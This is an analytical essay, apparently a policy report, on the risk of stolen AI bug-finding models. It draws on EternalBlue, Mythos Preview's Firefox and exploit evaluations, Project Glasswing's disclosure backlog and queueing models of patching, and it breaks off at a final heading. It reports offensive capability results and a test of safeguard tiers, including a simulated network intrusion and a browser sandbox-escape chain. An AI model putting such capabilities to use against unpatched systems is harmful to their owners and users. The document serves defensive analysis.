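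If someone steals an AI model that finds software flaws, its developer can't give vendors a complete list of the flaws the thief could find. The developer can report what its own searches have found, but the thief can search other software, including programs that neither the developer nor its partners have examined. NotPetya, for example, spread from a firm whose software mattered a great deal in Ukraine, but few defenders elsewhere would have had a reason to check that software. The thief can also search again after vendors have fixed the first set of flaws. One round of patching can close a fixed list of exploits, but to keep up with a stolen model, defenders would have to keep searching and patching every program the thief might choose.

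Stolen exploits are easier to use than a stolen model. The NSA had already done the hard work of making EternalBlue reliable, and anyone who downloaded it benefited. When malware that used it hit Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 2018, the city's chief information officer called it "commodity malware", sold on the dark web to criminals with no particular target in mind. A stolen model needs computing power and skilled operators to produce comparable exploits. It would be most useful to a state or a well-funded criminal group, at least until the thief began selling the exploits.

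### When the thief keeps quiet

The comparison fails in one important respect, because the Shadow Brokers published the exploits. Publication armed criminals and rival governments, but it also showed defenders what to fix. A state that steals a model may keep both the theft and the flaws it finds secret. Vendors would then have no warning, and the flaws would remain zero-days until somebody else found them or noticed an attack.

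A Chinese espionage group's use of NSA tools is a closer parallel. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* says researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release, Buckeye used a version of the tools against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. Its exploit combined two flaws. Microsoft fixed the first, which two of the leaked NSA exploits also used, in the March 2017 bulletin, at least 348 days after Buckeye began using it. The second was Buckeye's own zero-day. Symantec reported it to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019, almost three years after the first known attack.

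The known targets were few, and Symantec thinks the aim was probably to steal information. The same family of flaws contributed to billions of dollars in damage after publication, but caused little visible disruption during the longer period when a user had them and kept quiet. The damage from WannaCry and NotPetya is therefore a poor guide to what a state would do with a stolen model. The state might spy on a few targets for years, or save its exploits for a war and use many at once.

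How Buckeye got the tools is unknown. Symantec's best-supported explanation is that Buckeye rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed the tools by using them. A state that attacks with flaws found by a stolen model would run the same risk. But a defender who captured one of its exploits would learn about only the flaws that exploit used, and the state could run the model again to find others.

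## Claude Mythos Preview and Firefox: finding and exploiting flaws in bulk

A thief who wanted a stolen model to replace the analysts behind EternalBlue would need it to both find flaws and turn them into exploits. A model may be good at one and poor at the other. Some of the most detailed public evidence on both abilities comes from tests on the Firefox browser, which Anthropic's researchers chose because it is complex and one of the most heavily checked open-source programs in the world.

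### How a model searches code

Before language models could do this work, automated searches for flaws relied largely on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or unexpected inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing finds many real flaws, but it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use and one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains far more pieces than any real frame would, and random input is very unlikely to produce such a frame.

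A language model works more like a human reviewer, who reads the source code and asks what could go wrong. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where an error might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it gives up or produces a report with an input that triggers the flaw.

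The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of the model then work at once, each on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. Finally, another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.

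A model's bug reports are much more reliable when it can run the program. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws just by reading high-risk code, and got too many false alarms to use the method widely. A standard testing tool can confirm that an error in how a program handles memory is real. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs an earlier model reported to Mozilla were genuine. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the same accuracy may not carry over to mistakes in a program's logic, which often don't cause a crash.

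### The Firefox fixes

Those 112 reports came from Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model took twenty minutes to report its first flaw, which was in the JavaScript engine that runs the code in web pages. While the researchers were confirming and submitting it, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. The researchers went on to scan nearly 6,000 files.

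Mozilla classed 22 of the 112 bugs as security flaws and rated 14 of those as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that some of the less serious bugs were the kind fuzzers usually find, but that the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 in February.

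Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment, first using Opus 4.6 and later an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws from the first Mythos search. That is more than a year's worth of fixes at the 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called it "an extraordinary number", although he has been sceptical of the publicity around Mythos.

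Some press reports, such as Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), lead with a larger total. The two figures are compatible because 423 covers every Firefox release in April and every method of finding flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives this breakdown. The three middle figures are approximate because Mozilla says only that the 111 flaws they cover split roughly into thirds.

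| How the flaw came to light | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Mozilla's search system with other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Security Boulevard credits AI with 271 of the 423, which is too few. The first three rows add up to about 345, or roughly four in five, and some of the outside reporters may also have used AI.

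It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the better model. Mozilla says that over those months models became more capable and its own methods for directing them improved a great deal. The Opus 4.6 search took two weeks and used a different system. The roughly twelvefold increase, from 22 flaws to 271, therefore does not measure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and assumes that someone who tried hard enough could exploit any such flaw, but it generally doesn't check by building an exploit. A working exploit for one flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, a process with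 limited access to the rest of the computer, and an attacker needs another flaw to get out of it. Several of the reports Mozilla has made public describe these sandbox escape flaws, which are hard to find by fuzzing.

Some older defences held up well. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by the same general route, and Mozilla had redesigned the browser to block that route instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's logs show that the AI models tried this route many times and failed. A redesign like this can reduce the number of flaws faster than searching for them, because it also removes flaws that nobody has found.

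The Firefox team seems to have kept up with the reports. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. This suggests that Firefox did not cross the discovery threshold in April, even though the team fixed nearly 20 times as many flaws that month as in an average month of 2025. Few projects could find that many people, and the maintainers contacted through Project Glasswing have a large backlog.

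### From flaws to working exploits

In March, Ben Asher and colleagues thought defenders had the advantage because Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. They had given the model the Firefox flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. The researchers doubted the gap between finding and exploiting would last very long.

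It lasted about a month. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that when Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

Anthropic describes the test in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, which reports the results of its safety testing. The researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into 50 groups. Mythos Preview made five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. To succeed, it had to copy secret data to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. It attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's sandbox or other protections. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, so the exploits would not have worked on an updated browser even without those protections.

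Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. Anthropic then removed those two flaws and reran the test. *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the system card's charts, reports that the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably.

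An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so a model that can reliably find it among many others is dangerous. But the argument that an early theft is worse assumes the model can exploit a fair share of the flaws it finds, and four flaws from 50 groups of crashes is weak evidence for that. Later tests give a better estimate of the share.

| Test | Flaws in the test | Flaws Mythos Preview exploited | Share |
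|---|---|---|---|
| Recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Recent fixes to the core of Windows | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 157 | 17% |

The first two rows come from Xiao and colleagues' tests on published fixes. Mythos Preview needed about 12 hours to exploit the eight Firefox flaws, and a newer public model, Claude Opus 4.8, exploited two. Mythos Preview had no source code for Windows, yet it built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, although triggering a flaw is only a step towards exploiting it.

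*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the other two tests, which academic researchers built. ExploitBench uses flaws in the JavaScript engine behind the Chrome browser and includes one of the engine's own defences. No other model in the same set-up ever gained full control of the engine. ExploitGym covers many more programs, gives the model two hours for each flaw and turns the main protections off. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws under those conditions.

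In all four tests, someone else had already found the flaw, and the model received either the fix or an input that triggered the error. The researchers also selected certain types of flaw. A thief who searched for flaws in bulk might therefore get usable exploits from a smaller share of them than these percentages suggest.

Less public evidence is available about complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints of its browser exploits. These will let outsiders confirm later that it had the exploits in April, but did not let them check the exploits at the time. According to the system card, an outside tester's early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

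### Breaking into a network

Someone with a working exploit still has to get through the rest of a victim's network, often by using weaknesses that are already known. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this ability with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

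The simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked many common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute's testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so we can infer little from this about its skill with industrial equipment.

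OpenAI has since made a stronger claim about one of its own models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Both criteria require the ability to attack well-defended targets, which the institute's tests of Mythos Preview could not measure, but OpenAI itself judges whether its models meet them.

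### What a search costs

Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. One of those runs found a flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The code is from 1998, so the flaw was probably there for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody had reported it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

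The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, each cost about $500, though Anthropic doesn't say how many would be useful to an attacker. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws. Exploits cost more. The eight for Windows cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and one of the harder exploits for Linux cost less than $2,000 and took under a day.

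These are the charges for using the model through Anthropic's service. They don't cover the people who set up the searches and check the results, and someone who stole the model would have to supply the hardware. Even so, $1 million would pay for 50 searches the size of the one on OpenBSD. EternalBlue reportedly took the NSA's analysts almost a year, although an exploit that works reliably across the world's networks is much harder to build than most of these results.

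### Is Mythos overrated?

The main sceptical argument is that cheaper models can do much of the same work. Stanislav Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took flaws that Anthropic had highlighted and showed small models only the relevant code. All eight models he tested, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), spotted a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another came close, but most of the rest failed.

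Fort says these were not tests of searching a whole program. The models were given the right function, and finding it is a large part of the work, because a big program has many thousands of functions and nearly all of them are harmless. A good searcher must also recognise harmless code. After a reader raised this, Fort showed six of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials, and only one model was right every time. A system that did this across an operating system would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

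Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, followed Anthropic's method more closely by giving several models, including Opus 4.6, the whole files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asking them to look for problems. None found either flaw. AISLE then built a scanner that divides up the work for small models. Its *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone choosing the code by hand. The results differ partly because AISLE's scanner gives the models more help, which supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters as much as the model.

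As further evidence, AISLE says it has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, using models from several companies. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three published FreeBSD flaws each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle, though he notes that either company may have others it hasn't published. AISLE sells a system for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos, just as Anthropic benefits if they believe they do.

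Fort's case is weaker for exploits. He did not ask the small models to build working ones, and he accepts that Mythos-class models stand out in the inventive engineering this takes. If he is right about both finding and exploiting flaws, a thief would gain more from a stolen model's ability to turn flaws into exploits than from its ability to find them. Its help in finding flaws would be worth less than one would expect from the Firefox numbers, because anyone with a good enough system could already find many of them.

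The other common objection concerns curl, a program for transferring data that runs on an enormous number of devices. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after a scan of curl found only one flaw, of low severity. He had expected a long list, and other AI tools had already found a dozen or more.

But those earlier tools had already taken the easier flaws, as Stenberg accepts. Programmers have also rewritten the average line of curl more than four times, and the program does far less than a browser, so there are fewer places for flaws. The scan may therefore show how well people have checked curl more than how well Mythos searches. Similar results from large, complicated programs would be stronger evidence against the model, but Firefox gave the opposite result. The curl scan is encouraging on the question of depletion, because it suggests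 that repeated searches with different tools can leave a strong model with little to find.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that two models newer than Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to the first large-scale fuzzers, which did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but have since become a standard tool of defence. The researchers expect defenders to eventually use models to fix bugs before new code ships. Mozilla has similar plans for Firefox. It also argues that attackers have depended on flaws that skilled people could find but machines could not, and that they will lose this advantage if defenders' machines can find all of those flaws cheaply.

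This is the view of a company that develops and sells such models. The comparison with fuzzing is also imperfect, because a person must still write the exploit after a fuzzer crashes a program, whereas Mythos Preview can sometimes write the exploit itself.

Anthropic also predicts that the transition "will be fraught" and says attackers could gain the most in the short term if AI developers release models carelessly. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this class to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Until then, Anthropic is relying on restricted access to give defenders a head start, but those restrictions would not stop someone who had copied the model's weights.

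## Project Glasswing: discovery outruns repair

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the programme through which it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they fix what they find. Anthropic publishes running totals of findings and fixes for open-source software.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's named launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could search open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, but far more of the support went to running the model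 than to the people who would have to deal with the flaws it found.

At the launch, Anthropic argued that models with these abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, Anthropic gave a second reason for holding back a general release, which was that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

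In June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the new partners included power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

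On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme for security professionals and sorted applicants into three tiers by the kind of work they do. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes a test of the tiers on simulated attacks. Anthropic's filters stopped the generally available model at the first prompt in every trial, and stopped the version for defensive work in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the version for authorised attack testing, which succeeded in 34 of 50 trials, the same rate as the model without safeguards.

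### From candidate to fix

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each crash or suspected flaw the model finds becomes a "candidate", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as a finding that nobody has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them.

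Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the 22 May totals for reports and fixes. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* adds figures for the earlier stages. Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November figures on its dashboard.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people have reviewed | About 1,900 | 6,376 |
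| Candidates that reviewers confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without review (part of the line above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

The figure of about 1,900 comes from dividing the confirmed findings by the 90.8% confirmation rate that Anthropic gave at the time.

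Not all the reports in the table come from the confirmed findings. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates of flaws already reported, but Anthropic says that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. Until it does, they are zero-days that the maintainers may know nothing about. Anyone who broke into Anthropic and copied the list would have something like the NSA's store of exploits, although they would still have to write exploits for most of the flaws. Anthropic's public ledger shows only a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw until it is safe to publish the details.

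By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had said. From these results, Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. That estimate holds only if the unreviewed findings would be confirmed at the same rate.

By November the share confirmed as real had risen to 94.2%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that this figure covers only the 17% of candidates the firms had examined and includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. It measures whether the model describes real errors, which is not enough information for a maintainer deciding what to work on.

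### Why 97 fixes is a lower bound

Anthropic counts a fix only when it learns of one. Maintainers often correct a flaw without publishing a security advisory, and in those cases Anthropic uses Claude to search the project's changes for the fix. Anthropic says it probably misses some. Many of the reports were also only a few weeks old at the time of the May count, and Anthropic normally allows maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

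Anthropic blamed the low number partly on counting and timing, but it also said that its reports were adding to the load on people who already had too much to do, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably covers only fixed flaws, and maintainers had fixed just 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then.

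Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had fixes and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Keeping unfixed flaws secret is normal practice, but it meant outsiders had to take most of the findings on trust.

The dispute over counting continued into November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen compared the two sources and found that the dashboard's 629 fixes include those 217, as well as fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repair, but it is still small compared with 5,087 reports.

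VulnCheck has a stronger point about duplicates. It had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else finds the flaw first. The ledger listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,650 by November, nearly a quarter of its entries. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own results. But if most are independent finds, rediscovery is now more common than in the browser and phone data from before 2017, and a flaw waiting in the queue is more likely than before to be known to someone else.

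### What the partners found

Everything so far concerns open-source code that Anthropic scanned itself. The partners have found far more. After a month, they had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The network company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, or over a thousand a day. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical in severity.

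Todd notes two weaknesses in the 129,000 figure, both of which Anthropic acknowledges. It comes from a survey of only some of the partners, so the partners probably found more flaws than that. Fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had fixed, so it's unclear whether the partners are fixing flaws as fast as they find them.

Some indirect evidence suggests a surge in repair. According to the May update, a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June in CVE, the main public catalogue of flaws. That was more than three times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The partners were finding about 8,000 serious flaws a month, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean that most went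 unfixed, because a company that corrects a flaw in its own online service usually has no reason to add it to the catalogue.

### The queue in plain arithmetic

For the open-source findings, the rates of reporting and repair can be compared directly. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports and knew of 97 fixes. The daily rates for that period depend on when it began reporting, but over nine weeks they come to about 25 reports and 1.5 known fixes. Over the 164 days between the two snapshots, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of 3.2 fixes a day. Although the rate of known fixes roughly doubled, the number of reports without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

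A queue like this stays under control only if

*actionable arrivals per day* < *repair capacity per day*

A report is actionable if it describes a real flaw that somebody ought to fix. When actionable reports arrive faster than maintainers fix them, the backlog grows by the difference, which here is about 18 reports a day. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at 3.2 fixes a day would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog.

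These figures overstate the problem to the extent that reports are wrong. The best documented case is the data-transfer program curl. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. So six of the 25 reports they had assessed, or 24%, described real flaws.

Between May and November, Anthropic sent 1,395 reviewed reports and 2,096 unreviewed ones. If all the reviewed reports were actionable and the unreviewed ones were only as reliable as those sent to curl (24%), there would be about 12 actionable reports a day. Even if all the unreviewed reports were worthless, 8.5 a day would remain, more than twice the known rate of repair. The queue could be stable only if Anthropic didn't know about most of the fixes.

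The figure of 3.2 a day may understate the maintainers' capacity. They also handle reports from other people, and may leave a minor flaw for months because other work is more important. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. But the requests to slow down suggest that at least some projects had reached their limit.

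Candidates wait for human review before they join this queue. Between the snapshots, the models produced about 91 candidates a day, and people reviewed about 27. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked" on human checking. The company launched a scanner that open-source projects can ask to use, with the maintainers sorting the results themselves, and said it had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who wanted everything. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the work to the maintainers. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it gets so many. That saves its maintainers some effort but lets attackers read about those flaws before there is a fix.

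### A pool that refills

The arithmetic above treats the rate of discovery as fixed. In practice, finding flaws quickly should leave fewer to find, unless programmers keep adding more. Faghani's June 2026 model, in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, includes both effects.

Each computer system in the model has a pool of *U* undiscovered flaws and a backlog of *B* that people have found and not yet fixed. Programmers add *n* flaws to the pool each day. Searchers find a fraction *s* of the pool each day, and AI multiplies that fraction by *k*. A few flaws also vanish undiscovered when someone rewrites or retires the code. Leaving those out, the daily changes are

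change in *U* = *n* − *ksU*

change in *B* = *aksU* − *repairs*

where *a* is the share of finds that are actionable and repairs cannot exceed capacity. The backlog stays stable in the long run only if the average of *aksU* is below repair capacity.

The first equation implies that the pool stops shrinking when searchers find as many flaws as programmers add. In the long run, searchers therefore find *n* flaws per day, however good the search is. A better model temporarily raises the number of finds per day, which returns to its old level once the pool has shrunk.

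Suppose some software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. Programmers add 10 a day, and people find 0.1% of the undiscovered flaws a day, which is also 10. Then a new model makes searching ten times as effective. It finds 100 flaws on the first day, and the daily number falls back towards 10 as the number of undiscovered flaws shrinks to 1,000. If all the flaws found are real, the backlog depends on how many the maintainers can fix.

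| Fixes possible per day | Backlog peaks after | Size at the peak | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Never | No limit | Never |
| 20 | 220 days | 5,800 | 900 days |
| 40 | 110 days | 2,700 | 280 days |

Maintainers who can fix 20 flaws a day have twice the capacity they needed before the model arrived, but they still take about two and a half years to catch up. During that time, they fix 20 flaws a day while programmers add 10, so the stock of flaws, which includes the backlog, falls by only 10 a day. A model that searched a hundred times as well would not make the stock fall any faster. The value of a late theft to a thief therefore depends mostly on how many flaws defenders have repaired since the model appeared, and very little on how many they have found.

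Faghani adds two effects. When there are more findings than people can sort, serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. And because computers in an organisation trust one another, a backlog on one machine makes it easier for an attacker on a neighbouring machine to spread. Faghani shows that a break-in dies out if the organisation cleans or isolates machines faster than the attack spreads between them, and that a growing backlog makes this harder.

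Faghani ran the model on invented networks of 260 systems, with searching up to ten times as fast as before. In a network with a few central hubs, doubling repair capacity reduced the measure of overall risk to 0.66, while weakening the connections by 60% reduced it only to 0.83. Doing both reduced it to 0.62. In the abstract, Faghani claims the reverse for this kind of network, that dividing it into separate parts can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair alone. None of the inputs came from a real organisation, and Faghani describes the simulation as a check on how the model behaves.

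### A queue with attackers in it

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a different model, centered on how many times attackers exploit a flaw before defenders fix it.

New flaws appear at random, at an average rate *γ*. Defenders find each one after a random time, at rate *δ*, and add it to a single queue, where they fix flaws in order at rate *μ*. If *γ* is less than *μ*, the average time from joining the queue to being fixed is 1/(*μ* − *γ*). Delays therefore become long well before the queue is overloaded. If a team can fix ten flaws a day, a flaw spends half a day in the queue on average when eight arrive per day, and ten days when 9.9 arrive per day.

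Meanwhile, some attackers arrive at a flaw independently, and each attacker working on it attracts others at rate *λ*. Each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves at rate *θ*. When *λ* is larger than *θ*, the expected number of attackers grows exponentially at rate *λ* − *θ*.

The main result is that the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if this growth rate is below both *δ* and *μ* − *γ*. A few flaws stay open for a very long time. If attackers multiply faster than the chance of such a long delay shrinks, those few flaws push the average up without limit, even though each flaw suffers a finite number of exploits. Defenders with a fixed budget should therefore spend it so that *δ* and *μ* − *γ* are equal. Spending it all on finding flaws leaves repair as the weak point.

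Cosandal and colleagues then ask what happens if AI doubles both sides' capabilities. In their starting case, attackers grow at 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25, and *μ* − *γ* is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. After the doubling, attackers grow at 0.55 and defenders find flaws at only 0.50, so the average becomes infinite.

This result assumes that AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and moves on. If both rates double, the number of attackers grows at a rate of only 0.30, the average stays finite, and the same formula gives about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than at the start. The average also becomes infinite only if attackers' interest keeps growing for as long as a flaw is open. In a second version, where interest fades with time, the average cannot become infinite.

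Cosandal and colleagues ran simulations of at least a million flaws, and the results matched their formulas. This confirms the mathematics, but they did not fit the model to real data either. Fitting such a model should be possible, since earlier work they mention shows that an organisation's repair capacity can be worked out from the dates on which it found and fixed flaws. Their analysis also assumes that repair keeps up with new flaws, and they set aside the overloaded case as trivial because the queue grows. The open-source queue behind Glasswing appears to be overloaded, so for now we can learn more about it from the simple condition on arrivals and repairs than from the finer results.

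### What repair costs

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of a fix into five stages: producing candidate flaws, checking them, showing that they matter, preparing a correction, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has made the first stage very cheap, but this may change the total only a little. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 candidates cost $50 each to produce, and checking each takes four hours at $100 an hour. If 600 are real and each takes another ten hours to correct and release, the total is $1.05 million, or $1,750 per fix. Making the search free would save less than 5%. If only 240 are real, each fix costs $2,875 because people spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

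These costs don't include testing and installing the fix, which still takes many companies weeks or months, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026). More fixes mean more exposure, even if organisations install each one as quickly as before. An organisation that receives 100 relevant fixes a month and takes 43 days to finish installing each one, the recent median, has about 140 known unpatched flaws at any time. If the number of fixes rises three and a half times, as the June figures for serious flaws might suggest, it has about 500. To get back to 140, it would have to install each fix in 12 days.

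The total number of published flaws is rising too. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the CVE catalogue by 9 November, about 300 a day. At that pace the year's total would pass 100,000 at the start of December. VulnCheck could credit only 442 of the 93,450, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

Organisations can't install every patch at once, so they usually start with the flaws with the highest severity scores. Rocky Giglio, who runs the firm Cloud Security Pros, told Alspach that this has become riskier because AI can combine several lesser flaws into one attack. Jason Lewkowicz of the consultancy Accenture said about 80% of client conversations were at first about patching faster, but about 80% are now about changing the whole approach, including working out which systems an attacker can reach.

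So far attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. Of the 442, VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited. But Cosandal and colleagues cite a report of a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently published flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The first successful break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker then compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. An organisation that takes even 12 days to install a fix is relying on an attacker this fast not targeting it.

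### Models can write fixes too

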